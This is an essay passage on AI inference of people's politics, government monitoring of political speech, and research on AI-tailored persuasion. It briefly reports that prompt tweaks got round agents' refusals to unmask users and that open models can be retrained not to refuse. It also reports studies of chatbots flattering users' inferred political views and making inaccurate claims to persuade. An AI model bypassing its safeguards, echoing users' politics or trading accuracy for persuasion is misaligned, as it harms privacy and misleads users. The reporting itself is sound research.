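AI companies could train their models to refuse to profile people. In the survey by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of participants thought assistants should usually refuse, and 14% thought they should usually help. Current models vary widely in how often they refuse. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested models on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of requests, and DeepSeek V3 refused none. In the study that iTnews describes, agents sometimes declined to unmask users, but small changes to the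 prompt got around the refusals every time.

Refusals are especially difficult to design for political inference, because a political scientist studying 50,000 comments and a stalker looking at one can both ask, "Is the author of this comment closer to the Republicans or the Democrats?" A model given only the comment has no basis for distinguishing between them. Anyone can also download a capable open-weight model and retrain it not to refuse.

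In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an AI agent that would learn a user's privacy preferences, read websites' privacy policies and handle routine consent requests. It would ask the user about doubtful cases and warn them when a service was likely to draw sensitive inferences. This could spare people a lot of reading, but the agent only works with services that ask for consent, which Austrian Post did not do.

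## Government monitoring of political speech and its effect on what people say

A firm that guesses someone's politics can sell the guess or send unwanted advertising, but a government can refuse a visa, send agents to the person's home or open a criminal case. People who know this may stop saying legal things that officials might dislike. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*. The term does not cover illegal speech such as death threats, which the law is meant to deter.

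The case against monitoring is that governments collect the political speech of identifiable people, and that many of those people respond by keeping quiet. Someone could accept both claims and still support monitoring if it prevented enough violence.

News reports often treat three different acts as one. Suppose officials read posts about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. If they look for posts like "I know where that agent parks and I'll be waiting", they are *searching for threats*. If they also save or count posts like "ICE is a disgrace", they are *recording criticism*, which amounts to stance detection with ICE as the target. If they conclude from that post, and from the author's other posts about bicycles and oat milk, that the author is on the left, they are *inferring general views*. Few people object to searching for threats,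 but it involves reading many harmless posts, and it becomes recording criticism as soon as someone keeps them.

### What ICE asked its contractors to do

ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) normally investigates misconduct by the agency's staff, but it also pays contractors to look for threats against them. In a draft of the contract's objectives, ICE said that threats had increased over the previous two years, mostly online, and had led to physical attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. It wanted contractors to watch social media in real time and report imminent threats immediately.

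The same draft supports the charge that ICE sought to record criticism. ICE wanted contractors to sort posts into positive, neutral and negative, and to report the "total number of negative references to ICE". That total would not have to name anyone, and the draft called for detailed files, with addresses, Social Security numbers and relatives, only on people identified as threats.

In the draft, ICE asked for "psychological profiles", without specifying whose, and for signs that a person who had made a threat might carry it out, including "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The draft leaves open which groups count. ICE did not ask for anyone's party or ideology, but a contractor who has to judge whom a person sympathises with is inferring something close to a political view.

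The idea of counting criticism predates the draft. The Intercept found the draft nearly identical to a 2020 document, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with the company Barbaricum. The draft's list of websites still includes Vine and StumbleUpon, which both closed years ago.

*ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) describes the later version of the work statement, which went further and which ICE marked as final in May 2025. The statement names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. It required contractors to flag negative references to ICE in daily summaries and to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. Tracking one user's emotions for months creates a record of that person, unlike a daily total. *The Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University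 of California, Berkeley, revealed these requirements on 1 December 2026. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the resulting profiles can include people's locations and deleted messages.

In September 2025 ICE hired Amivero, a small Virginia company, to do the monitoring under a contract worth up to $8.19 million over three years. About 15 people work on it full-time, too few to read everything posted on nine platforms, so software presumably chooses the few posts they see. Such software easily mistakes a post's tone for its stance, and because real threats are rare, even an accurate program would mostly flag people who hadn't made any.

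These documents show what ICE ordered, which may differ from what Amivero delivers. ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment describes searches built on threat-related keywords. Most criticism contains no threatening words, so either the contractors also run broader searches or their counts of negative references leave out most of the criticism.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress free speech. It says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence, and cites an 8,000% increase in death threats. DHS would not give the underlying count, so the rise could be from 2 to 162 or from 200 to 16,200. In *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media*, Patel and Ruppert examined the four examples in the press release that announced the figure, and thought that at most two could be read as death threats.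 In one of the others, a caller left a voicemail hoping that all ICE officers would have their personal details published.

Some of the threats are real and have led to convictions, according to Talking Points Memo's *ICE's Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet*, which summarises an August 2026 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. OPR told a court it had investigated at least 131 incidents of threats or published personal details between January 2025 and March 2026. But DHS has also sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify anonymous critics. Agents have tracked people down at work and while travelling, and asked them to sign letters acknowledging that their comments about ICE "may" be a crime.

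### Other American programmes

A second ICE plan from 2025 is easy to confuse with the OPR contract. ICE asked companies for information about supplying contractors to search social media around the clock, 12 in Vermont and 16 in California, according to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*. They would mainly look for people whom ICE wants to arrest. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) reports that the contractors would sometimes have 30 minutes to produce a file on an urgent case, and that ICE would forbid them to create fake profiles. The reported plans cover searches for dangerous people and people to deport, and don't mention counting criticism or estimating anyone's politics, although a file on a wanted person could easily include the posts of friends and relatives.

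American agencies have recorded political activity on both sides before. In Trump's first term, an ICE unit that normally investigates organised crime compiled a spreadsheet of demonstrations in New York and labelled it "Anti-Trump Protests" (Common Dreams, 2019). In 2021, under Joe Biden, US Postal Service investigators used AI tools to follow posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G masts on Parler and Telegram, which had many right-wing users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) cites the postal case to persuade Republicans as well as Democrats that Congress should act.

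The OPR contract contains no request to infer people's general views. But ICE has had more reason to want such inferences since September 2025, when Trump ordered federal law enforcement to focus on ideologies that he said were motivating domestic terrorism. Patel and Ruppert list some of them, including "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The order gives investigators a reason to treat an opinion about capitalism as a lead, although it contains no instruction to score the public's posts for ideology.

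Ball opens an August 2026 article with a "near-future hypothetical" in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups and gather enough information for mass arrests. The same month, *The New York Times* reported that human agents in Minnesota had gone undercover to join group chats and attend meetings of left-leaning organisations. Officials had also obtained more than three years of financial records from an environmental group and a labour union. None of the organisations had been charged.

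### Reading visa holders' posts

The US government's clearest request for judgements about people's general views concerns foreigners. In March 2025 the State Department started "Catch and Revoke", a programme to use AI to search visa holders' social media for "pro-Hamas" activity. A later cable told consular officers to check every student visa applicant for hostility towards American culture, government or "founding principles", and for any "history of political activism", according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes both measures.

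"Catch and Revoke" is arguably a search for threats, since American law has long allowed officials to exclude supporters of terrorist groups. To find them, the software has to detect support for Hamas in what people write, which is difficult. A student who writes "Stop bombing Gaza" has taken a position on a war and said nothing about Hamas. A program that confuses opposition to the bombing with support for Hamas will still report the student.

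The cable covers the other two acts. A history of activism is a record of past political activity, whatever its aim. An officer has to infer hostility to a country's culture from a person's posts as a whole, because it isn't a position on any particular question. The government says it aims to protect the country from foreign terrorists and other threats to national security and public safety. It can also argue that it has more freedom to choose whom to admit than to punish people who already live there. That argument is weaker for "Catch and Revoke", which applies to people who have already received visas.

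In 2017 ICE planned software to make an even broader judgement, predicting whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The Brennan Center also opposed this plan. More than 50 computer scientists and other experts wrote that no existing method could measure this, and ICE dropped the automated prediction in 2018. Language models would now readily produce such predictions, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check them against.

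### Chinese companies and foreign politicians

Evidence about other countries often comes from leaks or from the companies whose AI models officials use. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. The documents indicate that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. They also describe the company searching Hong Kong Twitter accounts for influential participants in the debate over the 2020 national security law. The company wanted to know what people thought and whom they influenced, which goes well beyond searching for threats. GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles or working on Hong Kong, and said that its products mainly used open data.

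OpenAI reported a separate case in February 2025. It had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that used the model to edit sales material and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the material, the tool looked for posts about Chinese politics, particularly calls to protest in Western countries, and sent reports to Chinese embassies and security services. If that is accurate, the tool recorded criticism by people living outside China. OpenAI could see what the users had typed but couldn't confirm that the embassies had received anything. The sales material is also weak evidence of what the tool did, because sellers have reason to exaggerate.

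### Lawmakers, journalists and everyone else

*Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that a staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had built a tool that went through 114,647 posts, most of them by lawmakers and journalists. Many people would be alarmed to find their own posts in such a collection but would not mind finding a senator's.

The strongest reason to treat lawmakers differently is that they ask for power on the basis of their views. Voters need to know when a senator has changed position, and a tool that finds old posts helps them find out. A senator can also correct a mistake in front of a large audience, while a nurse whom a program wrongly labels an extremist may never learn of the label.

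Journalists are a harder case because they publish for strangers and should expect criticism of what they publish, but most don't ask the public to judge their politics, and some news organisations forbid them to reveal any. A press office could use a list of reporters by apparent party to decide whose calls to return. In 2019 *Common Dreams* reported that American border officials had used Facebook data to compile dossiers on journalists, lawyers and advocates working with migrants. The fact that the journalists' work was public hardly makes the dossiers acceptable.

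Whether a person is well known matters less than what the profiler can do to them. Jeffries's office can't arrest or deport anyone, though a party leader can influence who gets access and whom Congress investigates. GoLaxy allegedly profiled members of Congress, who are among the most public people in the United States, and those profiles are worrying because of who might use them and for what. Errors matter for public figures too. A tool that labelled 114,647 posts with 95% accuracy would get about 5,700 of them wrong, and each error would be attached to a named person whom a careless aide could misquote.

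### What American courts can stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but reading a public post generally doesn't count as a search, because its author has already shown it to everyone. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get several days of a phone's location records from the phone company. Phone users hadn't published their movements, which distinguishes those records from public posts, although a lawyer could argue that ten years of posts reveal more than a week of movements. Patel and Ruppert add that DHS considers itself free to buy location data from brokers without a warrant, despite the 2018 ruling.

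The First Amendment is a better basis for a challenge. It protects free speech, including harsh and even hateful criticism of officials, but not true threats. Since 2023, a true threat has required that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk of being taken seriously. Getting a court to hear the case is difficult. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whose political meetings the US Army had been watching argued that the surveillance itself discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they had not shown that the Army had caused them any specific harm or was about to.

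David Streever sent the acting director of ICE a critical but non-threatening email about an immigration operation. OPR agents came to his home in June 2026, then found him while he was travelling and gave him a "Warning Notice", which he refused to sign. He is suing in Washington with the help of a free speech organisation. His case shows how OPR has treated non-threatening criticism, but it is little evidence about social media monitoring, since ICE learned of his opinion from his own email.

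Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions Challenge Alleged Government Surveillance Program Targeting Noncitizens* summarises two other lawsuits, both of which challenge whole programmes. In October 2025 three unions sued the State Department in New York. They allege that the government uses AI to monitor the online speech of every visa holder and other noncitizen in the country, and they want the court to stop the programme and bar officials from relying on its records. The tracker lists the case as still in litigation. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued in California over the collection of data about protesters and people who observe arrests. They say DHS retaliated against some of them by cancelling their fast-track privileges at airports, which is the kind of concrete harm the plaintiffs in *Laird* lacked.

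Disputes over individual subpoenas have moved faster, with mixed results. When DHS tried to identify 11 Reddit accounts that had criticised the government, Reddit objected to every request and DHS withdrew them all. *The Wall Street Journal* found ten people who had resisted being identified. By August 2026, judges had upheld grand jury subpoenas in four of these cases, DHS had given up in three, and three were pending. Nobody had been charged. Truthout's *More Details Emerge of Trump's Secret Use of ICE to Spy* notes that some of the requests relied on a power meant for calculating import duties. When DHS withdraws such a request, no judge rules on whether it was lawful, so the agency can try again with someone who has no lawyer.

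Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to ban federally funded law enforcement agencies from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations. Police could still follow a suspect's public posts. The ban would clearly stop agencies from counting negative references to ICE. It is less clear whether they could still scan everyone's posts for threats, because that also requires scoring the tone and intent of harmless posts. A ban on storing posts that contain no threat might better separate scanning for threats from tracking criticism.

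### Whether people really say less

David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Verge that ICE's social media monitoring has a chilling effect as large as the monitoring itself (Reader Supported News reposted the article as *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*). His comparison is hard to check because, although the scale of the monitoring is at least partly on record, nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write.

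Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia tried to get round this by measuring reading. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, chosen from a list of terrorism-related words that DHS used to monitor social media. He compared their monthly views before and after the revelations, over 32 months in all, with an equation of this form:

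views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on. *b* is the trend before the revelations, *c* is the sudden jump or fall when they came, and *d* is the change in the trend. In an invented example, views were rising by 40,000 a month and should have reached 3 million at the time of the revelations, but were only 2.4 million and then fell by 20,000 a month. Here *c* is −600,000, a fall of 20%, and *d* is −60,000.

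Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell suddenly after Snowden's revelations, by between 20% and 30% depending on the measure, and that a rising trend became a falling one. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar fall, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic can't explain it. But interest in terrorism depends heavily on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the revelations, could have raised the earlier figures, and Penney had to treat the article on Hamas separately because a war in Gaza had increased its traffic. The sudden fall is more convincing evidence than the long-term trend, since many other things happened over the following year. The study also measured reading rather than speech, and someone who is afraid to look up al-Qaeda may still be willing to criticise a president.

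Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment, also from 2016, dealt with speech directly. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the NSA monitors what citizens do online. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or write about the subject. Among people who thought they were in the minority, the reminder made many less willing to speak. The effect was strongest among those who considered surveillance justified. People who say they have nothing to hide may therefore be especially likely to stay silent when they disagree with the majority.

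Random assignment provides much stronger evidence that the reminder caused the difference than there is that Snowden's disclosures caused the fall in Wikipedia views. However, the sample was small, Stoycheff divided it further by opinion and attitude, and nobody actually posted anything. A reminder seen seconds before the question may also have a stronger effect than a news story read a month earlier.

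People report larger effects when asked about hypothetical surveillance. In a survey of about 1,200 American internet users that Penney published in 2017, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. Many of them had presumably heard of Snowden by then and were still posting, so their answers probably overstate how much they would hold back.

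The best evidence against a general chill comes from a much harsher government, Saudi Arabia's. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) used more than 300 million tweets and Google search data to study what happened after it imprisoned well-known people for online dissent. Those imprisoned mostly stopped criticising the government after their release, but their followers criticised it more, including by calling for regime change, and other prominent critics carried on. The arrests drew attention to the prisoners' causes and did not reduce dissent overall. These findings may not apply to quiet monitoring, which creates no famous prisoners to rally around. Researchers also can't tell from tweets how many people never started criticising the government.

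If fear depends on what a person has to lose, the current American programmes should affect noncitizens most. A student on a visa who criticises ICE risks having to leave the country, whereas a citizen risks an unpleasant visit. In a survey by the unions in the New York case, more than 60% of United Auto Workers respondents who knew about the monitoring said they had changed what they did on social media. The true share could be much lower, because the unions needed evidence of concrete harm and worried members were probably more likely to reply.

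A stronger study would compare how often citizens and noncitizens posted about immigration before and after they learned of the monitoring. Nobody appears to have published such a study, perhaps because researchers would have to collect the political posts of thousands of named people and record which of them could be deported.

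## Whether knowing a person's politics makes them easier to manipulate

A political campaign that has worked out someone's views usually wants that person's vote, or wants the person not to vote at all. Suppose a campaign's software infers that a retired nurse leans towards the other party and worries about her pension. The campaign could send her several kinds of message:

- An accurate summary of its plan to raise nurses' pensions would be *persuasion*, because it gives her a reason that she can check.
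- An invented report that the other party will abolish her pension would be *manipulation*, which influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.
- A false notice that polling day has moved would be *suppression of turnout*, which keeps opponents from voting.

If the software had labelled her a supporter, the campaign might only need to remind her to vote, which is *mobilisation*.

Fitting a message to its reader isn't manipulative in itself. Doctors, for example, explain the same diagnosis differently to a child and to an engineer. But a party that promises nurses bigger pensions and taxpayers a smaller pensions bill can deceive both groups if neither sees the other's message.

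The argument that political inference makes people easier to manipulate combines five claims:

1. Software can infer people's political views.
2. Campaigns can fit messages to those views.
3. Fitted messages work better than a message written for everybody.
4. The gain is large enough to matter.
5. The public cannot see it happening.

Campaigns can tolerate the error rates of current inference because a wasted ad costs them little. Writing many versions of a message has also become cheap. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked two LLMs to rewrite real Facebook ads for people who score high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait. A separate program scored how well each version suited open people. The scores for GPT-3's two versions hardly differed, but those for ChatGPT's differed by half a standard deviation.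 It is much less certain that such messages persuade people better, or that the gain matters.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

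The ICO (2020), Britain's privacy regulator, told Parliament what its investigators found on Cambridge Analytica's computers. The company's Facebook data came from a personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company estimated people's personalities from their Likes and sold the results to Cambridge Analytica, which eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. The two companies matched these people to voter files and consumer data by name, date of birth and location. A single record could then show a person's address, how often they voted, whether they were probably a Republican or a Democrat, and their predicted personality.

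The company advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. It found evidence of files with about 50 data points each on 160 million people and 3,000 each on 100 million. The company mostly used standard methods from free software. Its predictions had some success with people in the training data but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

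The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had helped to target ads in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data any campaign had used. It found no involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries and a little work on the membership data of UKIP, a pro-Brexit party. The rumour has persisted, and Simchon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the company had been involved in the Vote Leave campaign.

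The ICO did not estimate how many votes the company had changed. Measuring that would have required withholding the ads from a random group of voters and comparing them with the rest afterwards. The penalties were about data rather than votes. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the FTC approved a $5 billion fine in 2019. The affair is good evidence of a huge invasion of privacy, but it reveals almost nothing about whether messages tailored to their recipients work.

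### Whether fitted messages persuade better

A 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues came closest to imitating a real campaign. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to over 23,000 people, and trained a program to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the best ad overall, a random ad, or the ad the program chose for them.

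When the campaign had a single issue to promote, choosing each person's ad by one trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad raised support by 2 points, the chosen ads would raise it by 3.4. Adding more traits, up to four, didn't increase the effect. The advantage differed a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. A campaign could therefore gain from knowing someone's party, but it would gain little from having thousands of data points per person.

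Writing a new message for each reader has worked less well. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested messages of about 200 words written by GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. Some people got a message fitted to between one and nine of their traits, which could include party and ideology. Others got a message fitted to the wrong traits, a generic message, or no message. Compared with no message, the fitted messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 points on average, the wrongly fitted ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20. The effect of the fitted messages did not differ significantly from that of the wrongly fitted or generic ones, and fitting them to more traits did not help.

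Mistakes about the reader could make tailored messages less persuasive. On support for NATO, messages fitted to the right traits moved people by 5.62 points, and those fitted to the wrong ones moved them by 0.96. If a campaign guessed right for 80% of its readers, its tailored messages would move them by an average of 0.8 × 5.62 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 4.7 points, compared with 8.37 for the generic message.

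One likely reason for the different results is that Tappin's program had learned from how thousands of people reacted to actual ads. GPT-4 had to guess what, say, a religious Democrat in Ohio would find convincing, and may have relied on stereotypes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest something similar. When two other researchers warned against reading the GPT-4 result as proof that personalisation can't work, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either customised or interactive messages over a generic one.

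Simchon and colleagues did find a benefit, but they matched ads to personality, not politics. First 440 British people and later another 804 each rated ten real ads. They gave slightly higher ratings to ads that suited their level of openness. For ads rewritten by ChatGPT the effect was less than half as large, and for ads rewritten by GPT-3 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

People can rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change what they gave to charity.

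The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people debate for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without it. If we ignore ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812)).

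That comparison combines the effect of the information with the effect of arguing against an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the first effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be very large or nothing. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error.

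By far the largest experiment suggests that knowing a person's politics makes them only slightly easier to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They personalised the conversations by giving the models the person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. In some versions they also used party, ideology and other traits to train the system. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect, even though the models were given the information and didn't have to infer it.

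| Study | Participants | What the message fitted | Comparison | Gain from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Over 5,000 in the final test | One to four traits | Best single ad | 70% in the main test |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine traits | Generic GPT-4 message | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Simchon and colleagues | 440 to 804 per study | Openness | Ads that fitted less well | Slightly higher ratings in three of four studies |
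| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six traits | GPT-4 without the traits | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes traits | The same models without them | 0.43 points |

The format probably also affects how much a profile helps. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. In a conversation, even the "generic" version can adapt to the person by answering their objections, so a profile prepared in advance adds less.

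All of these models are old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) says that most research covers outdated models, and newer ones may be better at tailoring messages. Combining the existing studies doesn't help much yet. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, but it compared LLMs with human persuaders and did not compare tailored messages with generic ones.

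### What makes AI persuasive instead

The 2025 study found that models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to do this made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. It could also make the model less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

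Making false claims is an obvious way to manipulate people, and it doesn't require knowing anything about them. But the false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' study may have been a by-product rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In a second round, the debaters had coaching, but the models still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to replies of about 50 words at human speed. The models' advantage seems to have come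 from how much they could write rather than from insight into the reader.

### From a small gain to votes

Small effects can still decide close elections. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a candidate is about to lose by 10,000 votes. The following example works out what personalisation could do for that candidate, assuming that:

- the campaign gets 100,000 voters to have a full conversation with an AI;
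- each point on the 100-point scale equals one voter in 100 switching sides, which is generous, because people change their minds about a policy more easily than about a candidate;
- 40% of the effect lasts until election day, since 36% to 42% of it remained after a month in the 2025 study;
- the other side does nothing similar.

The number of voters who switch is the number of people reached, multiplied by the effect and by the share of the effect that lasts. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

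| | Effect at first | Effect on election day | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 9.4 points | 3.76 points | 3,760 | 7,520 |
| Part due to personalisation | 0.43 points | 0.172 points | 172 | 344 |

Personalisation supplies about 3% of the votes the candidate needs. To close the gap through personalisation alone, the campaign would have to hold these conversations with about 2.9 million of the 5 million voters. The conversations themselves come much closer to changing the result, but few people are likely to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot unless somebody pays them, as the researchers did.

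### Choosing whom to mobilise

Inferred politics may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than for deciding what to say. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat about something else, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A campaign that wants action should therefore talk to its supporters, which requires identifying them first.

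Suppose a reminder raises turnout by one point among everyone who gets it. The lead it produces is:

extra lead = people contacted × rise in turnout × (2 × share who are supporters − 1)

If the campaign sends the reminder to 100,000 random people in an evenly divided state, it adds 500 votes to each side and gains no lead. If it sends the reminder to 100,000 people of whom 80% are supporters, it adds 800 votes to its own side and 200 to the other, a lead of 600. That is more than the 344 votes that personalisation added above, even though everybody gets the same message and a reminder costs far less than a conversation.

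Political ads had only a modest effect on turnout in a large field experiment during the 2020 American presidential election. A group opposed to Trump showed ads to voters in five contested states for eight months, but withheld them from a random part of its list of 2 million people. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom statistical models had rated as leaning towards Joe Biden. It fell by 0.3 points among those rated as leaning towards Trump, which could easily be chance. Aggarwal (2023) concludes that even large digital campaigns probably have modest effects on turnout in presidential elections.

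Campaigns can also use the same lists to keep people from voting. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. In one suppression ad from that election, a Russian operation used the name of a Black American group to tell people to boycott the vote. Non-white voters in contested states received the most suppression ads, particularly in counties where minorities were the majority.

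After adjusting for 35 other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that turnout was 1.86 points lower among people who had seen suppression ads than among people who had not. They say this amounts to 4.7 million votes, but that is about 1.86% of all American adults, so it would be true only if every adult had seen such an ad. Turnout was not significantly lower when the comparison was limited to people who had seen only other political ads, or to people who had seen no political ads. Among the most heavily targeted voters, the estimated drop was about 17 points, but that estimate is imprecise.

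Kim and colleagues counted attacks on a voter's preferred candidate and ads for third parties as suppression, though many voters would call those ordinary campaigning. The targeting they found followed race and location, so a campaign that wants to discourage a group of voters may not need to infer their politics if it knows where they live.

### Chatbots that guess their users' politics

Chatbot companies already have the long conversations that political campaigns would struggle to get. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and the chatbots can infer their views from the conversations.

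*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examines how access to a user's earlier conversations affects a model's sycophancy, or tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The researchers asked models to infer participants' politics and had the participants rate the answers. One sample answer takes a person's care about accurate data as a sign of a "practical, centrist mindset", a description that could fit many people. Another declines to guess because the user has never mentioned politics. Past conversations often made models more agreeable, but models echoed people's political views more only when they could infer those views accurately.

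ChatGPT can also carry a guess about a user's politics from one conversation to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by storing a few opinions for each of several invented users in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, without saying which party the user supported, and then asking questions on other subjects. ChatGPT's reasoning and vocabulary tended to match the politics those opinions implied.

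If a user writes that rents are too high and the government should cap them, a chatbot can agree. But if the user writes only "I'm a Democrat", the chatbot first has to assume what Democrats think about rent. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies users' political identities and opinions separately and finds that a model's political stance shifts with what it learns about the user. A Democrat who opposes rent control could therefore get an answer that wrongly assumes they support it.

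A chatbot that agrees with everyone can mislead people without favouring any party. If a conservative and a progressive both ask whether minimum wages destroy jobs, and the chatbot tells each mainly about the studies that suit them, both may think they have read a neutral summary. These chatbot studies measure the answers, not their effect on votes, and they are not evidence that a company has deliberately steered its users towards a party.

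### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

People are bad at noticing that a message was written for them. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants what kind of person would find the message they were given most convincing. Participants given a message tailored to them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those given a generic one to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

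Warnings have had mixed results. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to ads matched to people's personalities, but the matched ads kept a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 46% across two studies with 3,208 participants in total. People may not mind learning that an ad suits them, whereas the warning about the AI gives them a reason to doubt what it says.

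Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can make them less receptive to accurate corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Telling them that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

### The rules on political advertising

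Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses political opinions or other special category data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for people who consent. But the ban applies only to ads on platforms, so it doesn't stop a political party from emailing or texting people whose political views it has labelled itself.

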